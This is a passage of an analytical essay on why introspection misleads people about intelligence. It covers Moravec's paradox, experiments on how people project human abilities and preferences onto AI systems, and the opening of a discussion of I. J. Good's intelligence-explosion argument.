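Nisbett and Wilson argued that people know the contents of their minds, such as what they are feeling or looking at, but have little or no access to the processes behind them. People asked for their mother's maiden name usually produce it at once but can't say how they found it. Yet people do have an answer when asked why they took a job or enjoyed a party, and Nisbett and Wilson wanted to know where those answers come from.

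In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, 52 passers-by chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether it had mattered, virtually everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that some may have done so to avoid looking foolish.

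Embarrassment is a less likely explanation in another study, in which 81 students memorised pairs of words and later did a word-association task. Students who had learned the pair "ocean-moon", for example, were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, the pairs raised the share of students giving the expected answer from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. When the experimenters suggested that the pairs had influenced them, about a third agreed that this was probable. These reports bore little relation to the real effects. For some answers nobody reported an influence, and for one, the number of students who reported an influence was more than twice the number probably affected.

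In a 1931 experiment, the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to fasten a weight to one cord and set it swinging. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier had also shown some of them a weight twirling on a cord, a hint he knew to be useless. All of these people credited the useless hint and denied that the useful one had helped.

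Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer questions about their reasons by judging what would be a plausible cause, much as an outsider would. To test this, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows had women read a long file on a job applicant. They varied five facts about the applicant, including whether she was attractive, had superb academic credentials or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her on four qualities and then reported how much each fact had influenced each rating. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would influence their own judgments. In the table, 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

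| Rating of the applicant | Match between readers' reports and the real effects | Match between readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How likeable she was | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers correctly identified what had influenced their ratings of a woman's intelligence, but outsiders' guesses also correlated with the real effects at 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson therefore wanted to count people's reports as evidence of self-knowledge only if they were more accurate than an outsider's guesses.

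Each of these correlations rests on only five facts, so the ones near zero are very imprecise. Critics who reanalysed the data with different statistics found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own reasoning. Nisbett and Wilson had also picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. People can clearly be mistaken about their reasons without noticing, but we can't tell from these studies how often this happens in ordinary life.

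### Explaining a zipper

People often become less confident that they understand something when they have to explain it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, their participants rated how well they understood how 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, work on a 7-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations for four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

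Intelligence may seem easy to understand partly because people confuse being able to use something with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" and wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. Everyone is practised at using a mind, so people who can recall a name or plan a journey may feel they know how remembering and planning work. Easy access to answers may add to the illusion, since *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people mistake information they could get from a search engine or an AI for knowledge they already have.

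Everyday psychology gets some things right. *The People versus Behavioral Science*, a study of what makes people obey rules, found that the public's views broadly agreed with the research. It also suggests that the agreement may weaken when people have to describe how a process works. This happens in physics, where most people know about force and gravity but make mistakes when they explain what happens to a tossed object.

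People overestimate their understanding of a decision more when a person makes it than when an algorithm does. In *The Human Black-Box* (2022), Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner asked about 1,200 people recruited online to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood the way a person or an algorithm makes a certain decision. Half gave their rating straight away, and the other half had to explain the process first.

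| Decision | Person, rated straight away | Person, rated after explaining | Algorithm, rated straight away | Algorithm, rated after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a defendant will reoffend (judge) | 5.35 | 3.22 | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| How good a job applicant is (recruiter) | 5.92 | 3.74 | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| What a medical scan shows (radiologist) | 4.69 | 2.94 | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Few of these people can have known how a radiologist reads a scan. Bonezzi and colleagues think the participants imagined how they would do it themselves and assumed that a radiologist does the same. To test this, they told some people that it is easy to judge whether a defendant will reoffend, and others that it is very difficult. After trying to explain how a judge does it, people who had been told it was easy lowered their ratings of their own understanding by 1.38 points, while those who had been told it was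 difficult lowered theirs by only 0.48. For an algorithm, what people had been told made no reliable difference to the drop. In another experiment, having people list how they differed from a radiologist cut the drop from 1.06 points to 0.36.

The experiments measured how confident people were, not how much they knew. Even after giving explanations, people rated their understanding of the recruiter higher than their understanding of the algorithm. They may have been right, since many of them have probably sat through job interviews.

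### Thinking aloud

Looking inward has also led to good science when researchers asked people to report their thoughts rather than give reasons for what they did. Starting in the 1950s, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, asked people to say whatever went through their minds as they worked on puzzles. They then wrote a program meant to take the same steps and compared its steps with the transcript.

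One of their puzzles was DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. Since 5 + 5 = 10, T must be 0, with 1 carried. The next column adds two Ls and the carried 1, so R is odd. In the leftmost column R is more than 5, so it must be 7 or 9. People who think aloud mention many of these steps, along with guesses and dead ends. A program that predicts a different order of steps from the one a person reports is a wrong model of that person, even if it finds the right answer.

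Newell and Simon took the method they called means-ends analysis from such transcripts. The solver compares the present situation with the goal and picks an action that would reduce the difference. If that action isn't possible yet, making it possible becomes the next goal. Their General Problem Solver, a program of the late 1950s, solved logic problems this way, and its steps matched a good part of what students said while solving the same problems.

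Anders Ericsson and Simon later set out when to trust such reports. People are most reliable when they say, during a task, what they already have in mind. They are less reliable afterwards, because they forget, and least reliable when someone asks them why they did something, because they have to work out an answer. Explaining can also change the thinking itself. Fox, Ericsson and Best combined 94 studies in 2011 and found that thinking aloud made practically no difference to how well people did a task, but that people did better when they described or explained their thoughts.

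Nisbett and Wilson mostly asked people about causes after the event, so their results conflict less with think-aloud research than the long argument between the two camps suggests. They allowed that people might do better if interrupted in the middle of a process. They also expected people to identify a cause correctly when it was noticeable and plausible and there were few other plausible causes. For example, they would have trusted a car mechanic's account of how to tell an ignition fault from a carburettor fault, because mechanics learn explicit rules and find out whether they were right. But they thought the mechanic would be remembering the rules rather than observing a thought.

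Even a perfect transcript leaves out whatever the speaker doesn't notice. Nobody solving DONALD + GERALD reports how they recognised the letter D.

### Programs without the unconscious part

Early AI programs had the same gap, because they started where conscious reasoning starts, with a problem that a person had already turned into symbols. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes Simon's view that everything of interest in cognition happens above 100 milliseconds, "the time it takes you to recognize your mother". But recognising a face proved much harder to program than proving a theorem in elementary logic. Researchers had little warning, because recognising a face takes no conscious effort. In 1960 Simon expected that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

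In the 1980s, companies built "expert systems" by having specialists write down the rules they worked by and putting those rules into a program. The programs often failed in new situations because, as Mitchell explains, the specialists had also been relying on common sense that they were not aware of using.

In the 1960s, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted that most of the problem of artificial intelligence would be solved within a generation. He later explained the slow progress by saying that "easy things are hard", and added that people are least aware of what their minds do best. The opposite assumption, that what is easy for us will be easy for a machine, is one of four fallacies that Mitchell blames for overconfident forecasts. She finds it in a 2016 remark by the AI researcher Andrew Ng that AI could probably soon automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a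 second.

Mitchell also criticises treating each success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence, which assumes a single scale from one to the other. The engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. She also lists as a fallacy the idea that intelligence is all in the brain, and that the body only supplies its input and acts on its output. Her objection to this idea is more contested than the others, since programs without bodies have improved greatly since she wrote.

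The remaining fallacy Mitchell describes concerns vocabulary. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized "wishful mnemonics", the practice of naming parts of a program after the mental abilities its author hoped they would have. A programmer who calls the main loop UNDERSTAND may mislead many people, including himself. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 and seeing whether the programmer could still persuade anyone that it understood something. Mitchell found the same habit in the names of tests. When programs scored higher than people on tests of "reading comprehension", journalists wrote headlines saying that computers were getting better than humans at reading. Some of the programs had used statistical shortcuts to get the answers, and the tests covered only a small part of what people mean by reading.

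But reversing our intuitions about what is easy for machines is not reliable either. In 2021, Mitchell listed carrying on a conversation among the things that are hardest for machines, yet ChatGPT could do it when it came out the following year.

### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it is comparatively easy to make computers play draughts or take intelligence tests as well as an adult, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He argued that evolution has had about a billion years to develop the parts of the brain that control seeing and moving, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. He called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and believed it seems difficult only because people have not had time to become good at it.

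*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) takes the paradox as a sign that human ability is specialised. On this view, Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, is good at chess only compared with other people, because humans evolved to do other things.

Moravec's paradox has a weak version and a strong one. The weak version is that the effort a task takes us is a poor guide to how hard it is to build a machine that does it. The experiments on introspection support this, since people don't notice most of the work their minds do. The strong version is that whatever is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa. Only the strong version would let a forecaster predict which abilities machines will gain next, but the experiments don't imply it.

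Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, uses the bold version for this purpose. He had language models score about 19,000 work tasks on four features, including how much digital training data exists and how much people differ in skill. Large differences in skill, as in mathematics, are supposed to indicate that an ability evolved recently and is therefore within a machine's reach. Management and scientific and technical jobs scored as the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, farming and construction as the least. Schaal's scores correlate at 0.72 with those of an earlier index, but that index also relied on a language model's judgments, so both could be wrong about which jobs machines will take over.

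### Was it ever a measured regularity?

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (*AI as Normal Technology*, January 2026), Arvind Narayanan looked for evidence for the paradox and reported that nobody had tested it. A test would compare how hard a sample of tasks is for people and for machines, but choosing the sample is difficult. Many tasks, such as telling how bright an image is, are easy for both, and AI researchers don't bother to discuss them. Many others, such as predicting hit songs or share prices, are hard for both, and serious researchers mostly avoid them. The remaining tasks, which are hard for one and easy for the other, attract the attention.

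The choice of which tasks to talk about could greatly change how human and machine difficulty appear to be related. Suppose 400 tasks include 100 that are easy for both humans and machines, 100 that are hard for both, 100 that are easy only for humans, and 100 that are easy only for machines. The correlation between human and machine difficulty is then zero. If people talk about all the tasks that are easy for only one of the two, but only 10 from each of the other groups, the correlation among the tasks they talk about is −0.82.

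Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. The reasoning programs that impressed Moravec worked in small, closed worlds with fixed rules, such as stacking blocks, and failed outside them. Computer vision was for years a standard example of a task that is hard for machines, until it improved dramatically around 2012. The timing depended on hardware, not evolution. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas by the 1980s, before Moravec's book appeared, but lacked the graphics chips to use them.

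Narayanan goes further and calls superhuman AI reasoning a myth, at least outside closed domains. Mathematics has been hard to reconcile with this view. By November 2026, AI had contributed to a computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends one of the most famous problems in mathematics. He might answer that mathematics suits machines because a computer can check a proof, whereas nobody can instantly grade a million legal arguments. This is a better guide than Moravec's to which tasks will be easy for machines, because we can tell in advance whether a computer can check the answers.

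### Questions that people find easy

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) published something close to the missing measurement. They wrote questions that need no expertise, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and later dropped those that fewer than three of four people could solve. The final test has 544 questions, made up of 136 originals and three close variants of each. They gave it to 18 models, most of which came out after they had finished writing the test.

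The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single attempt. People working alone with pen and paper got 90.8 percent of the 136 original questions right. So the best models were more accurate than a typical person on questions that the researchers had chosen because they were easy for people and hard for AI.

The models scored lower when they had to be right every time. Kelly and colleagues estimated how often a model would answer a question and its three variants correctly on all four attempts at each, for 16 correct answers in a row. The top five models did this for 86 percent of the questions on average, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, did it for 92.4 percent. Astra was right on 97.8 percent of single attempts, so it would have reached only about 70 percent (0.978¹⁶) if its errors had been scattered at random. It did better because it tended to fail the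 same few items repeatedly.

The models were weakest at seeing, as Moravec would have predicted. Errors of visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers across all 18 models, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. That share is high partly because 58 percent of the questions included a picture. But longer reasoning also did little for vision. When the researchers reduced one Google model's reasoning effort, its score for consistent answers fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and symbolic tasks and by only 3 on visual ones.

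Kelly and colleagues also compared 19 kinds of question and found that models tended to do better on the kinds that people did worse on, with a rank correlation of −0.64. This measures an inverse relationship, but in the kind of sample that Narayanan warned about, since it included only questions that were simple for people and that a model had got wrong. People's scores also varied little, from 76 percent correct on mathematical and symbolic questions to 84 percent on visual ones. Many of their errors were slips, such as leaving out a letter when listing the capitals in a sentence. People find that task tedious, and tedium has little to do with how recently their ancestors learned to reason.

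The inverse relationship between what is hard for people and what is hard for machines depends on which tasks one samples. *CogToM* (2026) tests whether models can work out what other people know, want and feel. On most of its tasks, the models' scores were about what one would predict from how often human experts agreed on the answer, so tasks that were harder for people were also harder for models. On the exceptions, the experts agreed more than 90 percent of the time, but the models mostly got between 30 and 80 percent right. The gap was largest on perception tasks, where the experts always agreed and the models got fewer than 30 percent right. Models were weak at perception in both studies.

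### Robots in November 2026

Moravec was a roboticist, and his paradox has held up best for movement. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a new model for controlling robots, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes as its most capable yet. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) that robots using the model closed the lid of a toolbox in 93 percent of attempts, took a hanging cup down and put it on a table in 75 percent, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52 percent. Most young children can do all three. That robots still failed at these tasks in the same month as the proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis illustrates the paradox well.

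But the previous model had never closed the lid or filled the dustpan, and had succeeded with the cup only 29 percent of the time. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. It succeeded 96 percent of the time, but failing one time in 25 would still be a serious problem in a car factory. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google did not disclose the number of attempts, how long they took or the speed of the line.

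Moravec's paradox doesn't predict how long robots will lag behind. If evolution explains the gap, one might expect it to last for decades. A shortage of data could explain it equally well, since the internet holds vast amounts of text but few records of what a hand does and feels as it sweeps a floor. A forecaster who favours that explanation would try to find out how fast robot makers are collecting such records, which doesn't require a theory of intelligence.

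## How people project human abilities onto machines

Projection means assuming that what is easy or hard for people is also easy or hard for another kind of system. A teacher who sees that a pupil can't add two fractions can predict that the pupil will probably fail at algebra too, because people usually learn the easy parts of a subject first. Observers tend to apply the same rule to machines, but it may not hold for them.

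The table gives invented success rates for two kinds of mathematics problem. Half of the people are strong at mathematics and half are weak.

| | Easy problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Strong people | 95% | 60% |
| Weak people | 60% | 10% |
| Machine | 70% | 70% |

Suppose half of people are strong and solve 60 percent of hard problems, while the other half are weak and solve 10 percent. An observer who knows nothing else about a person should give them a 35 percent chance on a hard problem. Weak people fail easy problems eight times as often as strong people, so if the person fails one, the chance that they are strong drops from one-half to one-ninth, and their chance on a hard problem drops to 16 percent. Failing a hard problem would have been weaker evidence, leaving a 25 percent chance on the next hard one. If a machine has a 70 percent chance on a hard problem even after failing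 an easy one, an observer who treats it like a person will still estimate 16 percent.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, describe projection with a formula. If a task has difficulty h for people and m for a machine, an observer acts as though its difficulty for the machine were

λh + (1 − λ)m

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree of projection. They decline to call projection an error. Someone who knows little about a machine has to start somewhere, and human performance is a familiar starting point. The same habit can mislead people about each other, as when a native speaker takes a foreigner's basic grammar mistake for a sign of poor education.

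Projecting human abilities onto a machine misleads forecasters most when the machine's abilities are "jagged", meaning that it fails at some tasks people find easy and succeeds at others they find hard. The term comes from a 2023 study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which management consultants did worse with GPT-4 than without it on a task outside its abilities. When abilities are jagged, one success or failure is a poor guide to the next, whether or not the gaps follow the pattern described by Moravec's paradox.

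### What one answer suggests about the next

Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from an international school test and measured each one's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82 percent correctly, compared with 67 percent for the average person. But it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, so how hard people found a problem did not predict whether ChatGPT would solve it.

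People expected ChatGPT to do worse on harder problems. A group of 911 predicted that it would get about 90 percent of the easiest problems right and 65 percent of the hardest. Another 222 people, asked about a randomly chosen person, predicted 85 and 30 percent. The expected drop was smaller for ChatGPT, partly because people thought it was better at mathematics in general. Among the tenth of participants most optimistic about other people, predictions about a person fell with difficulty almost exactly as predictions about ChatGPT did.

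The participants then saw how ChatGPT had done on one problem and revised their prediction for another. According to Dreyfuss and Raux's estimates, a success on one of the hardest problems raised expectations by about 13 percentage points more than a success on one of the easiest. A failure on an easy problem lowered expectations by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. Neither difference was justified, since ChatGPT's performance was unrelated to a problem's difficulty.

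People generalise from a machine's answer to one question to its ability on another only when the questions seem related. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 of these generalisations, using questions from 79 tasks ranging from law and literature to logic puzzles. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then change the estimate. Most people kept their estimate when the questions were paired at random, so the researchers trained a program to find pairs that would lead people to change it.

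Wrong answers changed people's minds more often than right ones. The researchers' statistical model of these judgments put the average chance of a revision at 46 percent after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one. In one example, people who saw a model fail a simple question about colour would be likely to revise their view of whether it could answer a hard chemistry question, but a correct answer would make little difference, which is also how a teacher would reason about a pupil.

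People distinguish less between subjects when judging a machine's ability than when judging another person's. In Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, 203 American online workers answered sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either another person or an "AI system". The researchers had chosen versions of UnifiedQA and GPT-3 to match the other people's accuracy in each topic.

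They analysed the estimates with item response theory, which test designers use to separate a candidate's ability from a question's difficulty. In its basic form, the chance of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d)))

where a is ability and d is difficulty. When the two are equal the chance is 50 percent, and when ability is one unit higher it is 73 percent. Kelly and colleagues fitted this kind of model to the scores that participants expected as well as to real scores, which showed what abilities they attributed to the other player. A version with a separate ability for each topic fitted better than one with a single ability, so participants did notice strengths and weaknesses. But they expected an AI system's abilities in the four topics to be much more closely correlated than a person's. The true correlations were similar for both.

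People know that someone who is good at art history may be hopeless at mathematics, but they expected the machine's abilities to be more even than another person's, so this isn't simply projection. Their own scores also predicted what they expected of the machine less well than what they expected of other people. Before receiving any feedback, they expected an AI system to get 3 more questions out of 12 right than they had themselves, and another person to get 0.8 more. After 16 rounds of feedback, they still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points above equally accurate people. People seem to think of the machine as a cleverer person with more even abilities, which is a poor model of a system whose abilities are uneven.

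### Deciding when to use the machine

These beliefs matter most when people decide which work to give a machine. Dreyfuss and Raux set up a choice in which the best policy was to divide the work between people and an AI. People solved 78 percent of the easy problems and 23 percent of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66 percent of each. With equal numbers of easy and hard problems, giving the easy ones to people and the hard ones to the AI would solve 72 percent, compared with 66 percent for using the AI for all of them.

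Participants assigned 60 problems one at a time, saw each result, and then chose a final policy for assigning problems. For 59 participants, the AI was called "Morgan" and had a human-like logo, and 34 percent of them chose to give it every problem. Another 58 used a "black box" described in impersonal language, and 15 percent of them chose to give it every problem. In the Morgan group, 55 percent divided the work correctly, compared with 73 percent in the black box group. These groups were small, and an earlier sample of 309 people only partly matched the results. People in that sample also gave the black box every problem less often, but they were no more likely to divide the work correctly with it, perhaps because many of them misjudged which problems were hard for people.

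The researchers' theory predicts such all-or-nothing choices. An employer who fully projects human abilities onto an AI and sees it beat people at one task will conclude that it has more ability and must also beat them at the other. If the AI loses, the employer will stop using it altogether. Dividing the work between people and the AI can never be a stable policy for this employer, even when it is the most profitable one.

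A more capable model can therefore give users worse results. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user soon sees the first model's limits and gives it only arithmetic, which it always gets right. The same user sees the second model do multivariable calculus and trusts it with everything. If the three kinds of question are equally common, the second model gets a third of them wrong.

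The better model leaves this user worse off only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good. If the user gains one point for each kind of question the model gets right and loses c points for each kind it gets wrong, the first model scores 1 and the better model scores 2 − c, which is lower only when c is greater than 1.

Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern when they scored eight real language models by how well people's expectations matched the models' answers. GPT-4 scored best for a user willing to rely on a model whenever it seemed more than 50 percent likely to be right, but worst for a user who required 99 percent confidence. This is probably because a strong model gives more right answers, and each one raises people's confidence in answers that turn out to be wrong. But at the 99 percent threshold all eight scores lay between 0.379 and 0.392, so the gap between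 GPT-4 and the other models was small. The expectations also came from a statistical model of the survey responses, and the people surveyed did not know which language model they were judging.

Projection can also make people give up on a machine that works well. ParentData, a website founded by the economist Emily Oster, has a chatbot called Dewey that answers parents' questions by finding the closest match among answers that people have already checked. When it makes a mistake, it gives a good answer to the wrong question. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, it might explain where to install one, or it might recommend a brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person would be more likely to make the first mistake.

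Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents five real exchanges with a chatbot called Dewey, three with helpful answers and two with useless ones. Half of the participants saw useless answers that a reasonable person might have given, and half saw stranger ones that other parents had rated equally useless. The strange answers reduced participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80 percent more than the more understandable ones did. When offered a link to Dewey or a link to articles, 39 percent of the participants who had seen the strange answers chose Dewey, compared with 49 percent of the others. Within three weeks, 1.3 percent had used Dewey, compared with 3.3 percent of the others. Those percentages represent only about 6 and 15 people, so the effect on use is much less certain than the effect on beliefs.

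### A result that points the other way

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected errors on easy tasks to put people off more than errors on hard ones, but did not find this effect. Their 577 American participants watched an AI tool draw ten diagrams from written descriptions. The researchers made the tool get one, three or five of the diagrams wrong, either the simplest or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the right to use the tool on new diagrams, with a prize of 50 cents for each success. Under the rules, the best strategy was to bid the amount they expected to win from a try, so someone who expected the tool to succeed half the time should have bid 25 cents.

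More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. The difficulty of the diagrams made no significant difference. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy ones and 25 cents after errors on hard ones.

The conflict with Dreyfuss and Raux is smaller than it looks. In their experiment, failing an easy problem lowered expected success by about 5 percentage points more than failing a hard one, a difference that would be worth 2.5 cents on a 50-cent prize. The bidding experiment can't rule out an effect of that size. Bids also responded weakly to everything, including how often the tool failed. Raising the failure rate from 10% to 50% cut the tool's value from 45 cents a try to 25, but average bids fell by only 6 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, and doubts about doing so may have kept all the bids low.

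Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can tolerate a strange pattern of errors if they can see it clearly. People trust calculators, for example, even though calculators can't hold a conversation. Their participants saw ten results in order of difficulty, followed by a summary, so the pattern was easy to notice. Those who noticed it could have bid less on easy diagrams and more on hard ones, which would have left the average bid almost unchanged. People in the mathematics experiment saw only one result and had to guess the rest from what they knew about people.

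Two other results fit this explanation only partly. Errors on easy diagrams reduced people's stated expectations of AI more than errors on hard ones, even though bids hardly changed. And among participants who rarely read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five errors on easy diagrams bid less than those who saw five on hard ones. The researchers found this second effect in an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated. If it holds, projection may be strongest in people with the least other information, as Dreyfuss and Raux would expect.

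### Expecting the machine to share our preferences

Many decisions, such as how much money to risk or give away, have no correct answer. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) had 300 Americans make nine such choices in January 2025. Participants then predicted what an AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o, would choose on average when acting for a human user. They earned a bonus for each prediction within 10 percent of the AI's actual average.

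The researchers measured projection with an index they call relative prediction accuracy:

r = 1 − |P − Y| / (|P − Y| + |P − X|)

P is the average prediction, X is people's average choice and Y is the AI's average choice. An index of 0 means people predicted their own average choice, and 1 means they predicted the AI's exactly, so a low index indicates strong projection. For example, participants with 100 tokens to share with a stranger gave away 27 on average. They predicted that GPT-4o would give 32, but it gave 49, which makes the index 1 − 17/(17 + 5), or about 0.2. The index ranged from 0.08 to 0.20 across the nine problems.

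The index ignores direction, so it can make people's predictions look better than they were. In one gamble, participants bet 32 tokens and predicted that GPT-4o would bet 36, but it bet 12. They got the direction wrong, yet the index is 0.15, the same as if they had correctly anticipated a little of the difference.

Individual participants also projected their own tastes onto the AI. A participant who gave away 10 tokens more than average predicted that the AI would give away about 3.5 more. Participants' memory of their own earlier answers doesn't fully explain this, because generous people also predicted more generosity in a sharing problem they had not faced themselves. In a later experiment, 300 other participants predicted what people would choose, and projected their own tastes to about the same degree. But their predictions were more accurate, because people resemble each other more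 than they resemble GPT-4o. Frequent AI users predicted the AI's choices no better than other participants did.

He and colleagues show that a person who underestimates a machine's bias can end up worse off when engineers reduce it. In an invented example, a person notices only half of the bias, the loss from delegating equals the square of the bias, and the loss from deciding quickly without the machine is 1. With a bias of 2.1, the person perceives 1.05, expects a loss of 1.10 from delegating, and decides alone. If engineers reduce the bias to 1.9, the person perceives 0.95, expects a loss of 0.90, and delegates, but the actual loss is 3.61. As in the calculus example, improving the machine makes the user's decision worse.

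### Time that AI does not save

People also misjudge how much a machine will help them even when it can clearly do the task. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 2,691 participants and 24 simple tasks, such as adding two numbers or naming an Olympic medallist. People expected a chatbot to save them 55.7 seconds per task on average, but it saved 7.5. On the easier versions of the tasks, they took about 10 seconds longer with the chatbot than without it.

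Their mistake was specific to AI. Participants predicted their own unaided times well and expected another person's help to save only about 11 seconds. With the chatbot, they took an average of 48.7 seconds to write a request and then had to read the reply. They may have thought about how fast the chatbot answers and forgotten the time they would spend writing and reading. This differs from projecting human difficulty onto a machine, but in both cases people go from a correct belief about what the machine can do to a wrong one about how useful it is.

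Using the chatbot did not correct the mistake. In the third study, people who had to use it for two tasks chose it for 44.5 percent of the next tasks, compared with 27.7 percent for those who had worked alone, and were more likely to think it saved time. This is a reason to be cautious about surveys in which workers estimate the hours AI saves them, such as Codreanu and colleagues' survey of scientists. But research tasks take much longer than the ones Yu and colleagues tested, so the time spent writing a request matters less.

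### From single tasks to society

The models named in these experiments range from UnifiedQA and GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and AI companies have since released far stronger ones. The best of them rarely fail the easy questions in Humanity's First Exam, so projection probably misleads users less often than it did. But these models are less consistent than a single attempt suggests, and someone who has seen a few good answers can still trust them too much.

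With better models, people may still project their own preferences onto machines. One group of researchers points out that when people with different preferences make different predictions about the same machine, most of them must be wrong, whatever the machine does.

None of these experiments asked anyone to forecast what would happen to an occupation or an economy, and most participants were paid online workers who spent a few minutes on tasks with small stakes. The results do show how people reason from one task to another, which forecasters often have to do too. A person who passes a bar exam can usually also interview a client and keep track of a case, so when a model passes, people may conclude that it can soon do a lawyer's job. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has warned against inferring competence from performance in this way. The experiments make it plausible that forecasters make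 this inference, but they can't show how often experts do so or how much it changes the dates they predict.

Forecasters also have to predict how users will project human abilities onto machines. Dreyfuss and Raux extended their theory to a machine that improves over time, and found that employers who project would adopt it too late and then use it for too many tasks. This would delay the social effects of AI and later exaggerate them. But the result assumes that employers never learn to judge the machine task by task. More than half of the people who worked with Morgan had learned to do this after 60 problems, and a company can test a machine on thousands of problems.

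## Arguments that run from intelligence to the future of society

Some forecasts about society start from a theory of intelligence rather than from a particular machine. The best known is the British statistician I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon lag far behind. People would never need to invent anything else, provided the first machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

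### Good's premises

Good took only a few sentences over this and left some of his premises unstated. Written out in full, there are six:

1. People can build a machine that outdoes everyone at every intellectual activity. Good supported this by analogy with the brain, and with measurements of how many neurons a brain has and how fast computers were getting.
2. Designing such a machine is an intellectual activity. The support is introspection, because designing feels like thinking.
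3. A machine that designs better than people do can design something better than itself. This is an analogy with human designers, who by then will have built a machine cleverer than they are.
4. Improvements don't get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them. Only measurement could establish this, and Good had none.
5. The machine can get the computers, materials and experimental results it needs. This is a question of economics, and Good only made rough guesses about costs.
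6. Society changes roughly as fast as the machine improves. Good relied on an analogy with outstanding people.

Design is only partly an intellectual activity, but the rest is easy to overlook because introspection shows designers only their own part of the work. A chip designer also depends on test results, suppliers and a factory that took years to build.

Good based his estimate of an ultraintelligent machine's value on a calculation that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world. He thought the machine might be worth a million times as much, though he allowed that its value could be negative. Some of his contemporaries saw no point in building a machine as clever as a person when people are so cheap to produce. Good answered that doubling the cost of such a machine would probably make it ultraintelligent, but he gave no evidence.

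He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. SuperintelligenceRecord, a website that collects predictions about AI, lists this prediction as a failure. The missed date doesn't refute the argument, since none of the premises depends on when the first machine arrives.

### A century of progress in ten years

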